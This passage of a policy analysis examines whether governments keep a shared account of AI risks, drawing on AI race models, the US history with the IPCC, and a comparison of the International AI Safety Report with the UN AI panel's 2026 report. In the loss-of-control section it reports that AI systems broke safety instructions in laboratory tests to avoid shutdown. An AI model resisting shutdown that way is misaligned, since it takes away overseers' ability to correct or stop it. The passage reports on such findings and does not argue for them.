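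The first case is not a realistic option for governments, since developers know a good deal about their own models. In practice, governments can choose between keeping capabilities private and making them public, and the better choice depends on how hostile the teams are. If the teams mind losing only half as much and μ is 0.5, the formulas give a risk of 78% with private information and 67% with public information.

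Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made the model more realistic by allowing for luck. In their version, the state that performs better doesn't always win, and a number *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. If the two states' performance levels are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)).

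When *m* is 0, each rival has a 50% chance of winning the race, regardless of who leads. When *m* is 6, a rival with a lead of 0.1 has about a 65% chance.

When capabilities are public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close cut safety. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, where the states are hostile, making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private when *m* is above about 6, and safer when it is below that.

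The paper illustrates both effects with Cold War history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built up its missiles quickly, and learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. A trusted public count might have slowed that race. But the launch of the Sputnik satellite, a public demonstration of capability, sped up another. Many other things influenced these decisions, so the cases are better as illustrations than as tests of the model.

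Both models are about information on capabilities, so they apply to part of a shared baseline, which is the public account of capabilities and risks that rivals would accept as a common starting point. If a trusted assessment found that Chinese AI systems were as close behind American ones as DeepSeek's own results suggested, rather than as far behind as CAISI estimated, both sides might feel more pressure to cut corners.

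The models don't account for rivals that disagree about the danger, because every team or state in them knows exactly how much a cut in safety raises the risk of disaster. They also don't allow for an agreement to slow down. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can hinder the trust such an agreement would need.

The model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) allows for this kind of restraint. Its two competitors are AI companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company can change how fast it develops AI at any time, and can see and respond to the other's choices. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits grows as the leading AI model gets further ahead of safety research.

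When the risk is low, the companies race. When it is high, racing at full speed no longer makes sense for either company, and both can keep to a safe pace without a government forcing them to. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending largely on what each company expects the other to do.

Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. A company that can hide its newest systems for a while is more tempted to cheat, because it can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. Public information about capabilities is therefore more useful to rivals trying to hold each other to a slower pace than to rivals in a one-off race. But the model assumes that the two companies agree on how large the risk is, so it doesn't cover a case in which one of them thinks the risk is low enough to justify racing.

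## What happened when the United States discounted international climate science?

The IPCC, the climate science panel that two UN agencies set up in 1988, has the longest record of how a real assessment fares when a leading power repeatedly changes its position on it. Models and experiments cannot show what happens over decades. Since 2001, American administrations have questioned the panel's findings, refused to endorse them, kept delegates at home and finally ordered a withdrawal from the panel.

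No other government appears to have followed the United States out of the IPCC, and American scientists still write for it. Even so, the IPCC was in serious difficulty by late 2026, partly because it had lost American funding. Its longest-running dispute, however, is among governments that stayed.

### How governments approve an IPCC report

The IPCC has 195 member governments, and thousands of scientists volunteer as its authors, according to Templeton and Wilkins (2026). Each assessment cycle produces three main reports, on climate science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it. Governments are involved at several stages:

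1. They agree on each report's outline and on a timetable.
2. They nominate authors, as observer organisations such as universities also can. A bureau of elected scientists makes the selection.
3. They comment on drafts, as outside experts do.
4. At a final meeting, their delegates go through the short Summary for Policymakers line by line. A sentence passes only when no government objects, and the authors attend to make sure the wording still fits the evidence.
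5. They accept the full report as a whole, without negotiating its sentences.

Acceptance means that governments consider the chapters "comprehensive, objective and balanced" (IPCC, 2024). Once chapters are accepted, authors can make only minor edits or changes that keep them consistent with the summary.

Supporters say the procedure gives governments shared ownership of the findings, since a government cannot easily dispute a sentence its own delegates approved. But a few governments can hold up all the others. Governments also need consensus on the IPCC's budget and timetable, so the same few can delay a report before it is written.

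### The 2001 request to the National Academies

In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that required rich countries to limit their emissions. On 11 May the White House asked the US National Academy of Sciences where climate science was most and least certain. It also asked whether there were "any substantive differences" between the IPCC's reports and their summaries, according to the letter printed in the National Research Council's *Climate Change Science* (2001). The second question was in effect about whether diplomats had changed what the scientists wrote when they approved the summaries line by line.

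According to the National Academies' *Leading Climate Scientists Advise White House on Global Warming* (2001), a committee of 11 climate scientists answered in less than four weeks. The committee largely supported the IPCC, including its conclusion that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. It found that the IPCC's summary put less emphasis on the reasons for uncertainty, and more on the causes for concern, than the full report did. But the leading authors had consented to every change, and most mattered little.

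The United States stayed in the IPCC, American scientists kept writing for it, and its findings stood. The White House now had much the same answer from scientists it had chosen to ask, so the episode resembles the case in which a doubting government's own evidence raises its estimate of a danger. But Bush did not return to the Kyoto Protocol, since he could accept most of the science and still reject the treaty as too costly.

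### The 2018 dispute over one verb

In October 2018 governments met in South Korea to approve the summary of a special IPCC report on global warming of 1.5 degrees Celsius. The United States and Saudi Arabia dropped their objections there, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Stands with Russia and Saudi Arabia against Climate Science*. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Poland, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused.

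The State Department said it would "note" the report and thank the scientists, but would not welcome it, "as that would denote endorsement". The conference settled on welcoming the report's timely completion. In CNN's *COP24 climate conference*, Camilla Born of the think tank E3G called this an "elegant compromise" that recognised the report without judging its value.

The findings did not change, because governments had already approved the summary. The United States had not blocked any line of it in October but declined to endorse it in December, so line-by-line approval evidently does not stop a government from disowning the result. Three other governments also declined to endorse it, though all three were major oil exporters with their own reasons for doing so, and none of them left the IPCC.

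### Absent delegates and a new source of nominations

The Trump administration refused to let American delegates attend an IPCC session in Hangzhou, China, shortly before it began in February 2025, as Axios' *Scoop* (2025) first reported. This was the first American absence from an IPCC session, according to *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China* (Keating, McSweeney and Tandon, 2025). NASA also ended its contract for the ten staff who supported the IPCC's report on limiting climate change. Nine of them were American, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Blocked Federal Scientists from Attending Latest IPCC Meeting*. NASA's chief scientist, Kate Calvin, who co-led that report, did not attend the session either.

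The session went ahead with delegates from 124 countries, who agreed on outlines for all three main reports. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, told Keating and colleagues that about 60 members miss every meeting and that nobody there had mentioned the American absence. But the United States had been the IPCC's largest direct contributor, providing about 30% of voluntary contributions since 1988, more than four times as much as the next largest, the European Union. When Trump cut the money in 2017, other countries made up for it until the United States resumed paying.

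The federal government normally nominates American authors. When it seemed the government might not do so in 2025, universities that were already IPCC observers used their own right to nominate. Ten institutions, including Princeton, Yale and Rutgers, founded the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC that March, according to AGU's *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts*. AGU, a society for earth and space scientists, hosts the alliance.

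The universities' effort to nominate American scientists largely worked. Pamela McElwee, a Rutgers professor, said in Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work on Key Global Climate Reports* that American scientists were as well represented as in the previous cycle. The universities could replace the government's nominations much more easily than its money, support staff or seat in the negotiations.

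### The Energy Department's rival assessment

In July 2025 the Department of Energy published its own assessment of climate science. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen five researchers to write it, all known for doubting parts of the mainstream view. They argued that warming from carbon dioxide would probably do less economic damage than commonly believed, and that aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good. At the time, the administration was proposing to revoke a 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for federal limits on them.

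In 2001 the White House had put its doubts to an independent academy, but this time the department chose the authors itself. More than 85 scientists published a detailed rebuttal within about six weeks. In September the National Academies, on their own initiative, concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had grown stronger. The department disbanded its group that month, after environmental organisations sued.

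The rival assessment was used in a domestic argument about regulation. It did not change any IPCC finding, and no other government appears to have adopted it in place of the IPCC's work.

### The IPCC after the withdrawal order

Trump's withdrawal order of January 2026 covered the IPCC. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) counted 106 member countries at the next session, in Bangkok in March, down from 124 in Hangzhou. Attendance varies for many reasons, however, and there is no sign that any absent government had left the IPCC.

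The financial damage is clearer. Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) reported in March that the IPCC's budget was under significant pressure after the American withdrawal. In October, governments meeting in Addis Ababa could not agree on a budget for the rest of the assessment cycle, which left the IPCC in a "serious funding crisis", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

The IPCC's member governments finally agreed on a 2027 budget on 4 December. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, called this an encouraging signal of the organization's resilience. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the report on climate science, called the IPCC's announcement "misleading" because work would continue only "under very difficult conditions", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

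The governments still have no timetable for the three main reports, after failing to agree on one at six in-person sessions in a row. Many want all three in time for a UN review of climate action that ends in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal in calling for some of them to be published later, and China also argued for more time in Hangzhou. They say a compressed schedule would make it harder for scientists from developing countries to take part. Delegates in Addis Ababa identified four options, which would finish the last report between September 2028 and July 2029 (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*).

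Governments will discuss the timetable again in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had warned that they had to decide by the end of 2026 for all the reports to be published by the end of 2028, so at least one will probably come too late for the review.

This dispute began in 2024, while Biden was president, so American withdrawal did not cause it. The withdrawal may have weakened the governments that want earlier reports, but nobody can test that. In Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*, Mike Hulme, a geographer who studies the IPCC, described a wider "fraying of the tacit assumptions" that had held the panel together. The reports are unfinished, so it is too early to know whether the American absence will change their findings.

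### Climate cooperation between the United States and China

Climate cooperation between the United States and China has followed their presidents' policies and their other disputes more closely than it has followed how Washington regarded the IPCC. After George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, both countries joined a partnership on clean technology in 2005. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced emissions targets together in 2014. Cooperation between the two governments mostly lapsed in Donald Trump's first term and resumed under Joe Biden.

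Accepting the same science was not enough to keep the American and Chinese governments talking about climate. In August 2022, although the American government fully accepted the IPCC's findings, China suspended climate talks because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. The talks restarted the next year and appear to have lapsed again since Trump returned to office.

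But the IPCC's work was ready to use when the United States and China wanted to cooperate. In a joint declaration in Glasgow in November 2021, the two countries said the IPCC's latest report on climate science had alarmed them. They did not have to negotiate a new account of the problem first, even though the Trump administration had declined to endorse an IPCC report three years earlier.

### What usually follows when a state leaves

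In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022 and find that states later return in about half of cases. The United States has twice rejoined UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, after leaving it. It rejoined in 2023 partly to keep China from gaining influence in its absence.

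Most withdrawals do not lead other states to leave, but a powerful state's exit makes that more likely. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight more states had left by 2017.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, also tested whether withdrawals kill organisations. They used data on 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died. Their main results cover the 485 with enough information. In their statistical model, each kind of withdrawal has a coefficient, β, and multiplies an organisation's risk of dying the following year by e^β. The last column below converts their standard errors into a 95% range for that multiplier.

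| Who left | β (standard error) | Risk multiplied by | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any member | 0.455 (0.711) | 1.6 | 0.4 to 6.4 |
| A founding member | 1.664 (0.669) | 5.3 | 1.4 to 19.6 |
| An economically powerful member | −36.989 (0.288) | Almost 0 | Not meaningful |

The study found no clear effect when an average member leaves, but the range of estimates is too wide to rule out a large one. A founder's exit is associated with about five times the risk. That does not prove that the exit causes the increase, since founders may leave because an organisation is already failing. Founding states left the Warsaw Pact, for example, as the Cold War ended.

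Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas interpret the last row as a sign that organisations can become stronger after a powerful member leaves, because the others unite or reform. A coefficient that extreme more likely means that no organisation in the sample died in the year after such an exit, so the model had no deaths from which to estimate an effect. The counts are more informative. Of 51 organisations that lost an economically powerful member, 44 survived and five died. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also state that no organisation the United States left has died, but one of their tables includes the International Tin Council, which the United States left in 1982 and which died in 1990.

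The closest parallel to the IPCC's present trouble is probably the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left in the mid-1990s. UNIDO cut staff and restructured, which persuaded Britain and Germany to stay, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. The United States did not return, and Britain eventually left too, in 2012.

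These studies cover organisations founded on treaties, so they apply only by analogy to the IPCC, the International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel on AI, none of which rests on a treaty. The studies also count an organisation as surviving if it has three members, a secretariat and a full meeting at least once a decade, a standard that a scientific assessment could meet long after governments had stopped reading it.

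### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Scientists could answer the Energy Department quickly because most climate data are public. Research groups in the United States, Europe and Japan keep separate global temperature records and can check each other's work. When the American government left the IPCC, the panel lost money and staff but still had access to the evidence.

Much less of the evidence is public for frontier AI than for climate science. If the US government published a rival AI assessment based on unreleased models, outside scientists could check its reasoning but could not repeat its tests. American withdrawal could therefore damage an international AI assessment more than it damaged the IPCC, unless companies shared evidence that their government would not.

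The AI assessments have also had much less time to earn trust. The IPCC was 13 years old and completing its third assessment when Bush questioned it. The United States stopped backing the International AI Safety Report at its second full edition and opposed the UN panel's members before they had written anything.

The tendency of states to come back is less reassuring for AI because the field changes faster than climate science. A government that ignores climate science for four years can return while most of the findings are still valid. Over the same period, developers can build several generations of AI models, and a returning government would have missed the time when shared evidence could have affected how they built them.

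The AI assessments are better protected in other ways. Britain provides the Report's secretariat, so the United States could not cause a funding crisis like the IPCC's by leaving. The United States also has no membership to give up in the UN panel, whose members are individual experts. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas make the same point about the UN University, which has no member states but was on Trump's list in January.

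Governments have no vote on the Report, so a few of them cannot stall it as they have stalled the IPCC's timetable. In 2018 the United States disowned an IPCC summary that its own delegates had just approved, which suggests that the Report loses little by not requiring line-by-line approval, at least with a reluctant government.

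## Do governments still share a baseline without Washington?

Governments outside the United States still have a shared account of AI's capabilities and risks. The International AI Safety Report and the first report of the UN scientific panel agree on most of the main facts. American companies supply much of the evidence for both, even though the US government withheld its support from the Safety Report and voted against the panel's members. It is less clear how much governments use the findings.

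Four questions help to judge whether a baseline has survived:

- Do the two assessments agree with each other?
- Can their authors still get American evidence?
- Do governments use the findings?
- Do Washington and Beijing rely on the same facts?

The panel's co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, described their report as a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries that do not develop AI, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. Their stated aim does not show that governments treat the report that way.

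### What the two assessments found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, five months after the second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al., 2026). The International AI Safety Report drew on evidence published before December 2025, while the panel had data up to May 2026. The table compares their main findings on five topics.

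| Matter | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | UN scientific panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in capability | The length of software task that AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months | It doubles every four to seven months |
| Cyberattacks | One AI system found 77% of the flaws planted in a contest | The best models reproduced 83.1% of known flaws in a benchmark, up from 22.6% a year earlier |
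| Biological misuse | One model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures, but the effect on real risk is uncertain | AI is lowering the expertise needed, but the extent of the risk is poorly understood |
| Loss of control | Current systems lack the capabilities to pose this risk, but are improving in relevant areas | Reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking |
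| Safeguards | Improving, but users can still get around them | Unable to keep pace with capabilities |

Over two years, the length of task that AI agents can complete grows about elevenfold if it doubles every seven months and 64-fold if it doubles every four. The panel's higher rate partly reflects newer data from METR, an American organisation that measures this length. METR's figures show it doubling every 6.6 months over the longer run and every 4.6 months since October 2024.

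Test scores also rose between the two reports. Bengio and colleagues put leading models above 80% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and the panel put them at around 95%. An official who read only the February edition would have had outdated information by July, although neither report was wrong when it was written.

The panel had stronger evidence on cyberattacks because it could cite Anthropic's Mythos model. Mythos found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. With help from such models, Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in the browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Bengio and colleagues had reported that one attacker used AI to automate 80% to 90% of the work of an intrusion, but they knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish. Both reports note that defenders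 can use the same skills to find and fix flaws first.

Both reports make cautious claims about biological misuse. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which AI without the usual safeguards gave people substantial help with harmless tasks that resemble steps in acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies had found little or no effect. Researchers cannot simply test the actual steps, because that could break national security laws or weapons treaties. The panel gives no figures of its own and lists biological misuse among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions.

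The clearest difference is over loss of control. The Report's summary says that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control, which is its most reassuring finding on the subject. The panel's summary has no equivalent, and warns instead that AI systems have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. The two positions are compatible, since a system can be too weak to escape control even if nobody has a reliable method for controlling a stronger one. But an official who read only the panel's report might think the danger was closer than the Report suggests.

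### Two reports with some of the same authors

The agreement between the reports is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent. Bengio chairs the Report and co-chairs the panel. Bernhard Schölkopf, a German computer scientist, and Teresa Ludermir, a Brazilian one, are members of the panel and were senior advisers to the Report. The panel also cites the Report repeatedly, including for its "evidence dilemma".

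Both reports also use benchmark data collected by the research group Epoch AI, so a government that treated them as separate confirmations would count some of the same evidence twice.

The overlap has some advantages for a baseline. Governments do not have to choose between competing accounts, and Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a Brookings discussion in July thought the two reports had helped international forums converge on a similar list of risks. But a government that distrusts Bengio has a reason to discount both reports.

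### Where the American evidence comes from

A good deal of American evidence is still available to both reports, mainly because companies publish it. By the panel's count, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies made 91% of all notable models. Any assessment of the most capable models therefore depends heavily on what a few American companies disclose.

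The Report draws on OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's accounts of why they added safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic conducted the study that found substantial help with weapons-related tasks. Some of the evidence came from the US government. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the contest behind the 77% figure, and the Report also mentions NIST's tests of whether attackers can hijack AI agents.

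The panel used less evidence from American government testers. Its 386 references include work from several federal agencies but none from NIST or CAISI. CAISI had published few of its evaluations, so the panel had little to cite. The evidence is therefore missing more because of American secrecy than because the United States voted against the panel.

The panel acknowledges that government experts mostly see only the test data that developers choose to share, and that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Companies can also change what they publish at any time, and some withhold biological test results entirely because the details could help an attacker.

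The panel also applies one company's figure to the whole industry. It writes that AI developers are reportedly using AI to generate 75% of their new code, but its only source is a blog post by Google's chief executive. The figure may be roughly right for other companies, but the citation does not show that.

Chinese evidence is even scarcer. The panel cites technical papers on DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models in its history of open-source AI, but its detailed account of dangerous cyber capabilities covers American models. If Chinese laboratories have learned something important about how their own models fail, neither report is likely to include much of it. This matters for a baseline between rivals because Beijing can learn more from the published evidence about the risks of American models than Washington can about the risks of Chinese ones.

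### Doubts about the panel's independence

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel criticises developers for assessing themselves, then relies on those developers' evidence without explaining how it corrects for bias. The criticism is fair. The panel could have marked which figures came from companies with an interest in the result, or said how much weight it gave them.

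Tucker and colleagues also object to how little the panel discloses about its funding and its members' interests. The panel names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder whose wealth comes from technology. But it does not say how much each gave or on what conditions, and it publishes no declarations of members' interests. The European Medicines Agency, by comparison, puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database. Tucker and colleagues argue that readers have to take the panel's independence on trust, though they say none of this is evidence that donors or companies have captured it.

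Published declarations would help readers judge passages such as the panel's report that a health assistant in a national app was 93% accurate at initial diagnosis and beat a comparable foreign product. The text does not name the assistant, but the reference shows that it runs on GigaChat, the AI model of Sber, a Russian state-owned bank. In February, Ukraine had objected to a member nominated by Russia because of links with a state-owned bank. Nothing in the report suggests that any member chose the example to benefit a bank, and it may be a good example.

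Tucker and colleagues also ask whether governments can filter the panel's findings, as they can with the IPCC's summaries. The panel's report partly answers this by stating that the panel had full discretion over the content, that members have promised not to take instructions from any government, and that the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on substance. On paper, these rules give the panel more protection from governments than the IPCC has, because governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. When states negotiated the panel's design, developing countries wanted a way for governments to guide the panel and richer countries opposed it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

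The panel's handling of disagreement is weaker. Its mandate includes documenting where scientists disagree, but its report presents a "broad consensus" that no member is expected to endorse on every point. It does not identify the points members disputed. Tucker and colleagues ask the panel to publish its method for reaching conclusions and to set out competing views. Britain had made a similar request on the day the General Assembly appointed the members. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she is not a hostile outsider.

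Speed probably explains some of the report's faults. The members first met in March and finished in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, whereas each IPCC cycle takes six or seven years. The summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the main text gives 1940. A claim that AI tools improve learning when teachers are well prepared cites a 2017 study of a programme that gave children laptops. These mistakes don't affect the findings on cyberattacks or loss of control, but an unfriendly government could easily quote them.

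American critics could also quote passages that come close to advocacy. The panel describes its work as relevant to policy but not prescriptive, yet its report says that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, that agentic AI "demands action", and that a UN-based platform is a promising place for developers, governments and scientists to talk. A delegate who feared in February that the panel's science would lead to UN governance could cite the last of these as confirmation. The panel would be harder to dismiss if it left such suggestions to the Global Dialogue.

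Some critics object more to the panel's approach than to its procedures. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares the panel's definition of AI with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives", and the EU's AI Act describes systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The panel describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and does not mention a designer. Salvaggio thinks this could lead policymakers to overlook the people responsible. The concern is reasonable because governments might copy the definition into law. It applies less to the rest of the report, which repeatedly attributes risks to companies' decisions about design and release.

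The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, considers the panel redundant because UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union already do the same work. Its objection resembles the American complaint about overreach, although the group's politics are very different.

### How governments use the findings

Ministers can evidently value an assessment without putting it into a diplomatic text. In a foreword to the Report, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called it an essential tool for policymakers and looked forward to seeing it showcased at the summit in New Delhi. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, highlighted its coverage of "if-then" commitments, in which a developer agrees in advance what it will do if a model becomes dangerously capable. Later that month both governments endorsed the Delhi declaration, which mentions neither the Report nor any such commitment.

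In Geneva, the European Union called for an independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. Its appeal is stronger evidence of demand for a baseline than of its use.

There is better evidence that the International AI Safety Report has been used in law. According to Tanner and colleagues, the incident-reporting rules in SB 53, California's frontier AI law, cover four categories of risk and draw on the report and the state's own study. California passed the law in 2025, so it must have used an earlier edition. Most of the leading American developers are based in California, so an assessment that the federal government later declined to back has helped shape the duties of the companies it describes. The law may also produce new public evidence for future editions.

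Participants in the Brookings discussion said that the Report's division of risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks also appears in Chinese AI law, where it guides efforts to track them. The published summary does not name the speakers or the law, so this is weaker evidence than the Californian example. If they are right, officials in China and California both rely partly on the Report to organise information about AI risks.

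Many governments seem to want a baseline to focus on capacity-building, which they put ahead of safety in the consultation before the Geneva meeting. The panel reports that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Officials in these countries may find the sections on access and language more useful than those on frontier risks.

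The panel describes a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. A health ministry deciding whether to let clinics use a chatbot could act on these findings immediately, but the ministry has much less influence over whether an American company loses control of a model.

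Governments can share a baseline even if their priorities differ. Some participants in the Brookings discussion thought the panel's report had helped the UN widen its discussion from capacity-building to safety and security. Others found the Geneva talks abstract. According to UN News (2026), António Guterres said at the launch, "We can no longer say we did not know," and told governments not to wait.

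### Washington, Beijing and the same facts

Chinese institutions have repeated the panel's findings. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported Bengio's warning that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow. Within a week, Fudan University in Shanghai published an analysis, *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). Neither commits the Chinese government to anything, but state media would have had little reason to publicise the warning if Beijing wanted to discredit it.

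Washington's policies overlap with the assessments more than its political speech does. The June order on testing and the White House Accord together cover several of the dangers that the Report describes, although the president has publicly dismissed the existential threat.

Acting on the same danger is useful, but it doesn't give rival governments a common reference. In the SI Dialogue, each side can still cite tests that the other cannot check. The two governments share some fears, but they agree much less on what evidence they would publicly accept.

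### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China is also building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted the idea at that year's APEC summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' meeting. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish the organization, which will probably have its headquarters in the city.

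So far the organisation seems to complement the UN bodies more than compete with them. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation and offer to help other countries build AI capacity. This meets the priority governments expressed before the Geneva meeting, and it is separate from assessing evidence. China also supported the UN panel and has two scientists on it. Guterres spoke at the opening of the Shanghai conference (McNeil 2026, *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*), which suggests that the UN's leadership did not see the Chinese project as a threat.

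It is also still small. About four times as many countries voted to appoint the UN panel's members as signed the Chinese agreement. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and described the launch as more about appearances than clear commitments. They thought China had done more for other countries' AI capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

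Some participants worried that the new organisation and Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, would encourage countries to see AI governance as a choice between two camps. That could weaken a shared baseline even if neither group publishes a scientific report, because a government that depends on one side for chips or models may hesitate to endorse findings that embarrass its supplier.

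A separate Chinese initiative deals more directly with assessment. At a UN summit in Geneva in July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations around the world to pool their benchmarks and their capacity to evaluate AI models. If American and British testers take part, the project could produce results that both the United States and China have reason to trust. If they don't, and China remains outside the testing network that the United States helped to found, governments could end up with two sets of scores for the same models and no agreed way to explain the difference.
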